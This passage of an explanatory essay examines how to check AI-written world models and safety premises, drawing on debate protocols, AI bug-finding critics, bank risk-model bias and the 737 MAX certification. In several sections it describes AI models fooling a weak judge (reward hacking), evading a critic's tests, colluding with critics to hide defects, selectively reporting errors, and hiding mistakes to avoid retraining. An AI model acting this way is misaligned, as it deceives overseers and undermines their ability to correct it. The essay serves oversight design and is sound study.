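The author might still reply that the outage was planned maintenance, during which the feed line was shut and the tank couldn't overflow. The critic could answer with the flow meter's record for those 26 minutes, and the judge would only have to read it.

### What debate theory adds

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes exchanges like this as a zero-sum game. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as an empirical question.

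A debate can be short even when the full argument is enormous, because it follows only one line of it. Each side attacks what it considers the other's weakest point, so a dispute about the compressor never has to cover the pumps. In symbols, let H(q, x, y) be the judge's verdict on a task q, a model x and an objection y. The author can win a single round of criticism if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

meaning that there is a model the judge would accept whatever the critic said against it. Each further reply adds another "there exists" or "for all". Irving and colleagues show that with enough rounds and perfect play, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Real debaters don't play perfectly, and the paper offers this only as an analogy.

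In a small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. A debater could pick misleading pixels but couldn't forge one, and Irving and colleagues stress that debate needs evidence that debaters can't forge. Without such evidence, two systems couldn't usefully debate even a simple question such as whether a coin landed heads.

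A formal model supplies some of the evidence for settling disputes between competing AI systems. Software can settle any dispute about what the model's text says, and often disputes about what it implies, so neither system can misquote it undetected. But someone has to inspect the physical equipment to settle a dispute about whether two valves share a compressor.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

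A dishonest debater can hide a flaw where neither side can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a huge number that is the product of two primes. One debater claims that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into intervals and says that no interval contains a factor. A quick test shows the other debater that the number isn't prime, so one of the intervals must contain a factor. But finding the factor could take longer than the age of the universe, and under the usual rules a debater who can't point to the false statement loses.

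An AI could use the same trick in a world model by dividing the claim "this plant overflows less than once a century" into estimates for 1,000 parts. If the plant has overflowed twice in ten years, the critic has good reason to think that some estimate is wrong, but it may not know which.

An earlier solution required debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, which gives up the advantage of short debates. Prover-estimator debate changes the critic's task instead:

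1. The prover divides its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to them, without having to say which are false.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until it is small enough for a person to judge.

The prover receives a reward proportional to the estimator's error, but only if it was right about the direction of that error. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false and still maintain that the claim as a whole is false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error is about 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding it.

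### What the guarantee requires

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. An honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average winnings low, using computation comparable to the prover's, even if the prover's argument is deliberately tangled. An honest prover can win against any estimator, but only if it knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is *stable*. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being changed from its correct answer. The argument is stable with parameter ρ if, however those changes coincide,

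P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

A small ρ is better because the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. If any one of three safeguards is enough to prevent an accident, the conclusion changes only when all three subclaims change, so ρ is 1. If a proof needs all of its n premises, changing one premise is enough to undo it, so ρ is n. Safety proofs tend to be like this. With ten necessary premises at each of three levels, the guaranteed reward is one ten-thousandth of the reward for the argument with three safeguards. That is probably too weak a signal to train an AI on.

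The bound from stability is also no lower when the doubts are independent. For the argument "valve A will close or valve B will close", with a doubt of 0.001 about each valve, ρ is 1, so the bound on the doubt about the conclusion is 0.001, whereas independence would reduce that doubt to one in a million. The cautious model of the two valves also gave 0.001, for the same reason.

When a prover has no stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim even if the claim is true. The estimator's workload also grows with the number of subclaims per step, q, roughly as q × 2³ᵠ, which is about 1,500 for three subclaims and 11 billion for ten.

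The original version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the co-authors found the error and fixed it in a version dated July 2026. The corrected paper's guarantee is an average over many questions and assumes that people judge the smallest ones correctly, so it can't show that a model has the right probability for one rare accident.

### How many defects AI critics find

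Much of the best evidence comes from software. Logic bugs occur when a program breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, and they rarely cause the crashes that automated tools detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and the simplest methods worked best.

*Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports results on a benchmark of 21 logic bugs that developers had already patched. A model that simply reviewed the code found 11. A model that tried to prove informally that the code was correct, and treated each failure as a possible bug, found 8. The proof method found all 21 when the researchers told the model which rules the code should obey.

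When reviewing a safety specification, an AI critic may be excellent at finding violations of a stated rule and still miss half of the defects when it has to work out the rule itself. For example, it may not flag an empty tank if nobody has told it that the fire hoses need water.

The same runs turned up 316 other bugs, of which 189 were already fixed or known. One of the project's finds concerns the programming language Rust, which is designed so that ordinary code never reads memory the program has already released. When asked to prove this, Claude instead produced a five-line program that reads released memory, and an existing checking tool confirms the violation. With this program as a witness, developers could verify the bug, which was more than seven years old, without following Claude's reasoning.

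In a test closer to physical world models, a critic looked for flaws in clips that such models had generated. *VeriPhy: Agentic Physical Reasoning for World Model Evaluation and Refinement* (2026), which is unrelated to the robot project of the same name, reports that the critic found 340 of 502 flaws, and 375 (75%) when it used lessons drawn from earlier clips. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first 25 clips. The number of claims per clip also rose from 9.5 to 16.7, so the judge would have had about 76% more claims to check for 10% more flaws found.

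### False alarms

Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, asked several language models to fix programs repeatedly without telling them whether anything was wrong. The models consistently reported bugs in programs that had none, and broke correct programs at a higher rate than they repaired faulty ones. Often they kept adding and removing the same changes. An AI that revised its world model after every complaint from a critic could easily make it worse.

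When defects are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most complaints false. Suppose 10 of a model's 1,000 statements are faulty, and a critic flags all 10 along with 6% of the sound ones. The judge receives about 69 complaints, and only about one in seven is right. *RLVP* (2026) found that a critic with roughly this false-alarm rate was useless as a training reward, even though it missed no violations. A fixed rule that a computer could check worked in every run. If each complaint comes with a witness, the judge can at least reject the 59 false ones quickly.

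### The effect on judges

People who aren't experts will have to settle many disputes about a world model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics, such as mirror life. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI argued for one of the statements, which suggests that operators should not rely on an AI's account of a world model it wrote.

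Groups of judges did better, with a vote weighted by their confidence raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. About a third of the verdicts were still wrong, but these judges had only arguments to go on and couldn't run a trial or read a flow meter.

AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. In groups of similar AI judges, a minority that was right gave in to the majority more often than a minority that was wrong. The reverse was true in diverse groups, so a panel that rules on witnesses should probably mix different models.

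### When the critic finds nothing

When one critic finds no errors in a world model, another may still find some. In a forum comment, Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE says that the company's system found six vulnerabilities in the data-transfer tool curl after Anthropic's Mythos model had examined the code and the developers had fixed what it found. Fort has an interest in the comparison, but all six are listed in the public register of vulnerabilities. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* similarly describes bugs in blockchain software that Claude Opus 4.8 missed and formal verification revealed.

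If a critic finds no serious defect in a model, the strength of that evidence depends on the critic's detection rate. Suppose the operators think there is a 30% chance that the model has a serious defect, and the critic would find such a defect 75% of the time. Finding none lowers the chance to about 10%. At a detection rate of 95%, it would fall to 2%.

The operators can measure how often a critic finds defects by planting some in models they believe to be sound and counting how many it reports. Even if the critic finds all 21 of 21, as Claude did when it knew the rules, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that it finds at least 87% of similar defects. Real defects may also be harder to find than planted ones, particularly when they are omissions, so deleting the air supply from a model that includes it would be a better test than changing a number.

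### Blind spots in common

Language models make correlated errors, which suggests that a critic trained on the same text as the author may share its mistakes. One remedy is to use critics that work differently. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two tools that Google uses to find vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In six months, an AI system found 45 and a conventional fuzzer found 37, but only 25% of the bugs overlapped. Dedicated experiments indicated a potential overlap of about 60%. By either figure, a large share of the bugs could be found by only one of the tools, and Groß recommends using both.

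The equivalent of a fuzzer for a world model might be software that searches for strange histories the model permits, or that replays the plant's logs. Neither method relies on a language model to judge what is plausible.

### Rewards for trivial complaints

A critic that gets a fixed reward for every upheld complaint will look for whatever is easiest to show. It might report the same rounding error in 40 places and never investigate the air supply. The operators can instead reward the critic once for each underlying fault, and only if correcting the fault would make the proof fail. In the two-valve example, the critic would then get no reward for reporting a misspelled variable.

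They can also charge a fee for rejected complaints. If the critic gains b when the judge upholds its claim and loses f when the judge rejects it, filing is worthwhile when its probability p of being right satisfies

p > f / (b + f)

A reward of four times the fee discourages complaints with less than a 20% chance of success. But the operators would want to hear about a possible common cause of failure even if the critic was only 5% sure of it, so the reward for a defect that severe has to be more than 19 times the fee.

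Critics can also learn to win with bad arguments. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic largely prevented this and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. But in early runs the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. Word limits of 150 or fewer stopped this, but they also kept the critic from explaining complicated faults. A witness that software can check would avoid this trade-off, because its length can't sway the software.

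An AI author can also adapt to its critic. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic wrote tests for AI-generated code. When the critic stayed fixed during training, its tests became minor variations on earlier ones, and the code-writing model learned to avoid them by simplifying its output instead of fixing its bugs. When the critic kept training alongside the model and an outside program checked the critic's complaints, 93.3% of programs were correct, compared with 92.1% with the fixed critic.

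### Cooperation between author and critic

All of this assumes that the critic tries to win. If the author and the critic are copies of one AI, or share goals, the critic might fail to report a serious defect or report only harmless ones. Debate theory addresses this with zero-sum rewards. Kenton and colleagues used one model for both roles and split a fixed reward between the roles, so one could gain only if the other lost.

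That removes the incentive to cooperate only if the two systems have no aim other than the reward. If both also aim to have a dangerous plan carried out, getting it approved may matter more to them than any reward the operators offer. Kenton and colleagues found that training raised accuracy even when they had prompted the model to behave badly, which is mildly reassuring. But an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than an aim that a system conceals.

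The operators can make it harder for critics to cooperate in hiding defects by using several critics from different developers, keeping them from communicating, and rewarding only the first to report each defect. A defect then stays hidden only if every critic that finds it keeps quiet, and any one of them can collect the whole reward by reporting it. Planting defects also helps, because a critic that keeps quiet to protect the author will fail to report the planted defects too, unless it can tell them apart from the author's own. The critics should also include people and conventional software. A fuzzer finds fewer kinds of defect than a language model, but it will not collude to hide them.

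## Regulators that rely on risk models supplied by the firms they regulate

Banks, aircraft manufacturers and AI developers write risk assessments that regulators use to judge them. Like an AI that writes the premises of its own safety proof, these firms gain if a regulator approves an overly optimistic assessment. The best evidence of how this incentive affects assessments comes from banking, because loans and trades go wrong often enough for researchers to compare the banks' estimates with the results.

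### How a bank's model sets its own capital requirement

A bank's *capital* is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. It costs more than borrowed money, so banks usually want less of it than regulators do.

The international standards come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors. Its 1988 agreement sorted loans into a few broad categories with fixed *risk weights*. Since 2007, large banks have been able to calculate the weights with their own models. For a loan to a company, the simpler version of this approach has three steps:

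1. The bank's model estimates the probability that the company will default within a year.
2. A formula written by regulators turns this probability into a risk weight.
3. The bank multiplies the loan by the risk weight and must hold at least 8% of the result as capital.

Under the formula's standard assumptions, a €1 million loan with a default probability of 1% has a risk weight of about 92%, so the bank needs about €74,000 of capital for it. At a default probability of 0.5%, the weight is about 70% and the capital about €56,000. Halving the estimate therefore cuts the required capital by about a quarter.

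The formula is meant to ensure that capital covers a year's losses with 99.9% probability. Like the bound in a safety certificate, this bound depends on its premises. The regulators wrote the formula, but the bank supplies the default probabilities it uses.

Supervisors have to approve the bank's models first. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes how this worked in Germany. A bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and supervisors examined whether the model was suitable. The bank also had to revalidate the model every year. This took a lot of work because many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

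### Different estimates for the same borrower

German supervisors approved banks' risk models one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank could have some loans under its own models and others still under fixed risk weights. The bank reported default probabilities for both, but they affected its capital requirement only for the loans under its models.

Behn and colleagues tested whether the banks' incentives changed their estimates. They looked at companies that had borrowed from two banks, where only one bank's estimate affected its required capital. Both banks estimated the company's chance of defaulting within a year. The estimates that affected required capital were 22% to 29% lower, which reduced that capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

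The estimates were also lower than the actual default rates. From 2008 to 2012, banks estimated an average default probability of 1.8% for the loans under their models, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of these loans defaulted each year. If the banks had used the actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

A recession at the start of the period might explain some of the error, but the same banks' estimates for their other loans were about right or slightly too high. The banks also charged more interest on the loans under their models, an average of 8.8% compared with 7.9% on the others, which suggests that they knew these loans were not safer. The underestimates were largest where they saved the banks the most capital, and banks that were short of capital reported lower risks than other banks did for the same company.

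Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. They found no sign that banks lowered their existing estimates when a loan came under the new rules, and the bias was worse in loans issued after the reform. The models that supervisors had approved were better than the others at distinguishing companies that would default from those that wouldn't. A supervisor who tested only this ability would have had good reason to approve the models, even though they underestimated the overall risk.

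American data show a similar pattern. When several banks share one large loan, each reports its own estimate of the borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the estimates of 15 banks on 14,870 such loans from 2010 to 2013, using the median estimate for each loan as the benchmark. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risks. Estimates from a bank with little capital and one with plenty could differ by as much as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third.

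The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, and it was concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. Both findings suggest that the banks with low estimates were not simply less cautious. The low estimates also explained the loans' interest rates less well. The benchmark is rough, because on average only 2.4 banks reported on each loan.

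*Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) also found widely differing estimates among nine large US banks, but only a few banks' estimates were consistently high or low. The bias may therefore come from a minority of banks. A supervisor still has to identify those banks, and can't do so from the average across all banks.

### Penalties for losses that exceed the forecast

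Plosser and Santos point out that the rules set no specific penalty for a bank whose model of loan risk performs badly. The rules for trading risk do set one. A bank reports its *value at risk*, an amount that its trading losses should exceed on only one day in 100. Regulators then count the days on which actual losses exceeded this forecast, a check called back-testing.

The basic capital requirement in the period that researchers have studied was the value at risk over ten days multiplied by k, which depended on the number of these days in the past year:

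| Days in a year with losses above the forecast | Zone | Multiplier k |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3 |
| 5–9 | Yellow | Between 3 and 4 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 |

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly reports from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. With an accurate model, a bank's losses should exceed its value-at-risk estimate on about 0.63 days per quarter. The average was 0.54 over the whole period, but it was 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. The models were too cautious in calm markets and far too optimistic during the financial crisis.

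Rapid market changes explain part of this, so Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more of these days in the following quarter, more than twice the average number. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most need accurate figures.

Comparing banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones provides another test. Banks in the green zone have a strong reason to avoid the extra costs and scrutiny that banks in the yellow zone already face. Model quality is unlikely to change suddenly at the boundary, yet banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many days with excess losses in the next quarter as banks just inside the green zone.

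The multiplier is also a weak punishment. Let V be a bank's true value at risk and u the share by which it understates V. Even at the highest multiplier, understating saves capital if

4 × (1 − u) × V < 3 × V, which means u > 25%

A bank that understated its risk by 30% would hold 2.1V before anyone noticed and 2.8V afterwards, compared with 3V for an honest bank. Regulators would probably notice, because if losses were normally distributed, they would exceed this bank's forecast about 13 times a year. Besides raising the multiplier, regulators can order the bank to fix the model or stop using it. A smaller bias is harder to catch. If losses exceed the forecast twice as often as they should, the bank still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone for the year.

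Penalties seem to have only a limited effect on how banks build their models. The economist Sizova found that banks were only slightly more likely to report switching to a model that required more capital, and that these models performed worse afterwards. A bank can also lower its reported risk through choices that each look reasonable, such as how much past data to use. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with little capital tended to choose the less conservative methods.

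### Test portfolios and the output floor

Differences between banks' estimates are easier to interpret if every bank assesses the same assets. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) reports such an exercise with 32 large banks. According to American Banker's *Investors must look beyond banks capital ratios*, 22 of them came within one percentage point of a benchmark capital ratio of 10%, and the others were up to two points off. Two banks with the same loans and capital could therefore report ratios of 8% and 12%.

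The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes how the committee also gave 17 banks a set of imaginary trading portfolios. For the two broadest portfolios, the standard deviation of the banks' capital requirements was between 24% and 30% of the average. Making the banks use the same few technical assumptions, such as the length of the data period, removed about a third of the variation in value at risk.

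One result closely resembles the two-valve example. A portfolio is less risky than the sum of its parts because the parts are unlikely to all lose money at once. The size of this reduction depends on how closely their losses are related. For the broadest portfolio, the banks' estimates of the reduction ranged from 60% to 87%. If the separate risks added up to 100, one bank's model would leave 40 and another's only 13. The exercise was not designed to show which model was right, and the committee could not determine this from the results.

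The committee's main remedy for low estimates, agreed in 2017, is the *output floor*. A bank may still use its models, but its total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard method gives:

risk-weighted assets = max(the models' total, 0.725 × the standard total)

If the standard method gives 100 and a bank's models give 50, the bank has to use 72.5. Reporting a lower risk would not reduce that figure.

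The floor limits how much a bank can gain from a biased model, but it does not detect the bias. In the German data, the average risk weight was 49.0% for loans under the banks' models and 61.6% for their loans under the standard method. A floor at 72.5% of 61.6% would be 44.7%, so the loans whose risk was underestimated would have passed. This comparison is rough because the floor applies to a whole bank and the two groups contain different loans.

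A floor also has to come from someone other than the model's author. In one part of the trading exercise, the existing floor varied more between banks than the results of the models it was meant to limit, because the banks had calculated the floor with other models of their own.

The operators of a chemical plant could use the same idea by requiring every model of two similar valves to assume that at least 5% of failures have a common cause. The filling schedule in the two-valve example would then exceed its risk limit no matter how the AI described the valves.

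Governments differ on whether to adopt the output floor. The European Union is phasing it in between 2025 and 2030, and Britain plans to start in January 2027. US regulators included it in their 2023 proposal, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), but *US blows the floors off Basel III* reports that they have since abandoned it. But their March 2026 proposal would remove banks' own models altogether for credit and operational risk, according to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), which would leave much less for a floor to restrain.

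The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* predicts that the proposal will reduce the capital that large banks need. So stopping banks from using their own models does not guarantee stricter capital requirements. The rules are not yet final. *Bowman* (Schroeder 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote by the end of the year.

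### Regulators with models of their own

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has its own risk model of every operating commercial reactor in the country. The plants' owners have models too. When inspectors find a problem, such as a backup pump that would not have started, the commission's analysts use their model to calculate how much the problem raised the chance of damage to the reactor core. The commission uses the result to help decide how closely to inspect the plant afterwards. If the owner's model gives a much lower figure, the two sides have to work out why.

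The commission's models include common-cause failures, with probabilities estimated from a database of failures across the industry. An analyst who applied that approach to the tank would not start by assuming that the valves fail independently. But the commission's model of a plant is not fully independent of the owner's, because the commission gets much of its information about the plant from the owner. The method is affordable partly because the country has fewer than 100 reactors, and they change slowly.

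The Federal Reserve uses its own models for the annual stress tests of large banks. It invents a severe recession and uses the models to estimate how much each bank would lose. The results help set an extra capital requirement called the stress capital buffer. Each bank supplies data about its loans and trades, but it doesn't choose the model that estimates its losses.

### The dispute over publishing the stress-test models

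For years the Federal Reserve disclosed only part of how these models worked. Banks complained that their requirements changed unpredictably from year to year, and in December 2024 their trade associations sued. Bowman agreed with much of the criticism and objected to the limited transparency, the volatility and the lack of a meaningful way to appeal (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Governor Christopher Waller also supported disclosure, arguing in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that it would lead to better models and more confidence that the process was fair.

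Governor Michael Barr was the only member of the board to vote against the proposals. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) warned that publishing the models would let banks game the test and create "illusory comfort" about the strength of the financial system. According to a governor's statement published in April (Federal Reserve, 2025), a bank that knows which assets are riskier than the model estimates can move its money into them, which lowers its capital requirement without making it much safer.

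The same statement warns about a "one-way ratchet". Suppose the model has ten errors that each make the requirement one unit too high and ten that each make it one unit too low, so that they cancel out. If banks report only the errors that cost them money and the Federal Reserve corrects those, the requirement ends up ten units too low, even though every complaint was right. An untrusted AI that reviews a human-written world model could bias it in the same way by pointing out only the mistakes that block its plans.

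Barr also expects public comment to make the models slow to change. In early 2026 the Federal Reserve froze the banks' buffers at their existing levels while it considered comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, dissented because those levels were out of date. According to American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks*, he cites as a precedent the stress tests of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which he says became formulaic and missed growing risks, "with dire consequences".

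The board adopted the changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will now ask for comments each year on the hypothetical recessions and on important changes to the models. It will also average each bank's results over two years, starting in 2028 according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without much effect on their overall level.

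Some details of the stress tests make them harder to game. Banks with large trading operations will face two different market shocks each year, and the worse result will count. The Federal Reserve (2025) had also proposed to test banks' balance sheets as they stood on 30 September instead of 31 December, to leave time for comments on the scenarios. A bank can't rearrange its assets to suit a scenario it sees only after that date, though it can still rearrange them to suit a model it already knows.

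Both sides have a good argument, because secrecy hides the model's mistakes from banks that might exploit them, but also from outside experts who might catch them. Operators who rely on a world model can get some of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by showing the whole model to human reviewers and critics who don't make the plans, while keeping it from the AI that does. This would not work if the planning AI also wrote the model, since the AI would already know the model's weak points.

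### A false premise about pilots

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases, a wrong sensor reading caused a function called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

This design had passed a formal safety assessment. Aviation rules require failures with more severe effects to be rarer. A "major" failure can be allowed to happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only about once in a billion, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it with the ordinary controls.

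The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested unintended activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic flight-control software, in a simulator, but without simulating the sensor fault that would cause it. The test pilots therefore did not face the many other alarms that the fault set off in the real crashes. Many airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

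Boeing had evidence against its premise. In 2020 a US House committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful, and important officials at the Federal Aviation Administration did not know about the change. The agency had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

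If pilots had reacted as Boeing assumed, the classification would have been reasonable and one sensor might have been enough. An inspector who checked only whether the design met the standard for major failures would have found little wrong. Boeing's assumption about pilots put MCAS under that standard, which is 10,000 times less strict than the one for catastrophic failures, and the reviewers who might have challenged the assumption lacked some of the evidence.

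### AI laws that rely on developers' risk assessments

The main rules for advanced AI in Europe, California and New York all rely on developers to assess their own risks, and none requires a formal proof of safety. They differ mostly in what developers must show others.

| Rules | What the developer writes | Outside review | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A safety framework, and a report on each model for the EU's AI Office | Independent evaluators, with exceptions; the AI Office can also evaluate models | Voluntary, but the AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying law since August |
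| California's SB 53 | A public safety framework, and summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk | No required audit; developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | A public safety framework similar to California's | No required audit; a new state office will oversee developers | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The European code comes closest to requiring an independent check. A developer that signs it must bring in outside evaluators for its most capable models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. A developer that doesn't sign can show by other means that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Under that act, the AI Office can demand information, appoint independent experts and run its own evaluations, much as the nuclear commission can check an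 owner's figures with its own model. But the AI Office would need enough skilled staff to do this often.

California's law forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report serious dangers. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These provisions let the state punish a developer for lying, but not for making an optimistic assumption that it sincerely believes.

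All three sets of rules give the developer a large role in deciding how much risk is acceptable. In safety-proof terms, the developer helps write the specification as well as the world model. Bank regulators have never given banks that large a role, because the regulators write the capital formula themselves.

Governments also have institutes that test AI models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. These tests give regulators evidence that developers did not produce, although the institutes generally depend on developers for access. Testing what a model can do does not replace checking the assumptions about what it will do in a particular plant or market.

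### How far an AI resembles a regulated firm

The experience with banks suggests that operators should expect bias in AI-written premises even when nothing is trying to deceive them. The German results could arise without anyone entering a false number, because the banks had discretion and lower estimates saved them money. An AI that developers train or prompt to get its proposals approved would be in a similar position, and a reviewer facing 26,000 lines of premises would have the same problem as the supervisors who faced thousands of parameters.

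But the comparison is too optimistic in some ways. Researchers knew that the banks wanted to hold less capital, so they could work out where to look for bias, and they found it there. We may not know what an untrusted AI wants. If its aim is unusual, the false premise could be in a part of the model where the AI seems to have nothing to gain from one.

A firm can also lose money or face prosecution. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the aviation regulator. An AI has no money to lose, and threatening to switch it off or retrain it may not work the same way, since it might respond by hiding its mistakes better. The company that developed or used the AI could still be liable, which gives that company a reason to check the premises but does not change the AI's reasons for writing them.

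People within a firm can also disagree with one another. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The question did not prevent the crashes, but investigators later found a record of it. A group of AI agents that are copies of one model may include none that would raise such a question, unless the operators add people or rival AI systems to the group.

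An AI is easier to investigate than a bank in one respect. Behn and colleagues could compare estimates that affected capital with estimates that didn't only because of an accident of German bank regulation, but the operators of a plant can run this experiment whenever they like. They can ask the AI for the failure rates of 100 valves in one session, where the answers determine whether its schedule passes, and ask a fresh copy for the same rates in another, where nothing depends on them. If the rates are consistently lower in the first session, the AI's stake in the result is affecting its estimates. Equal rates are weaker evidence, because the AI may have recognised the test or may be equally wrong in both sessions.
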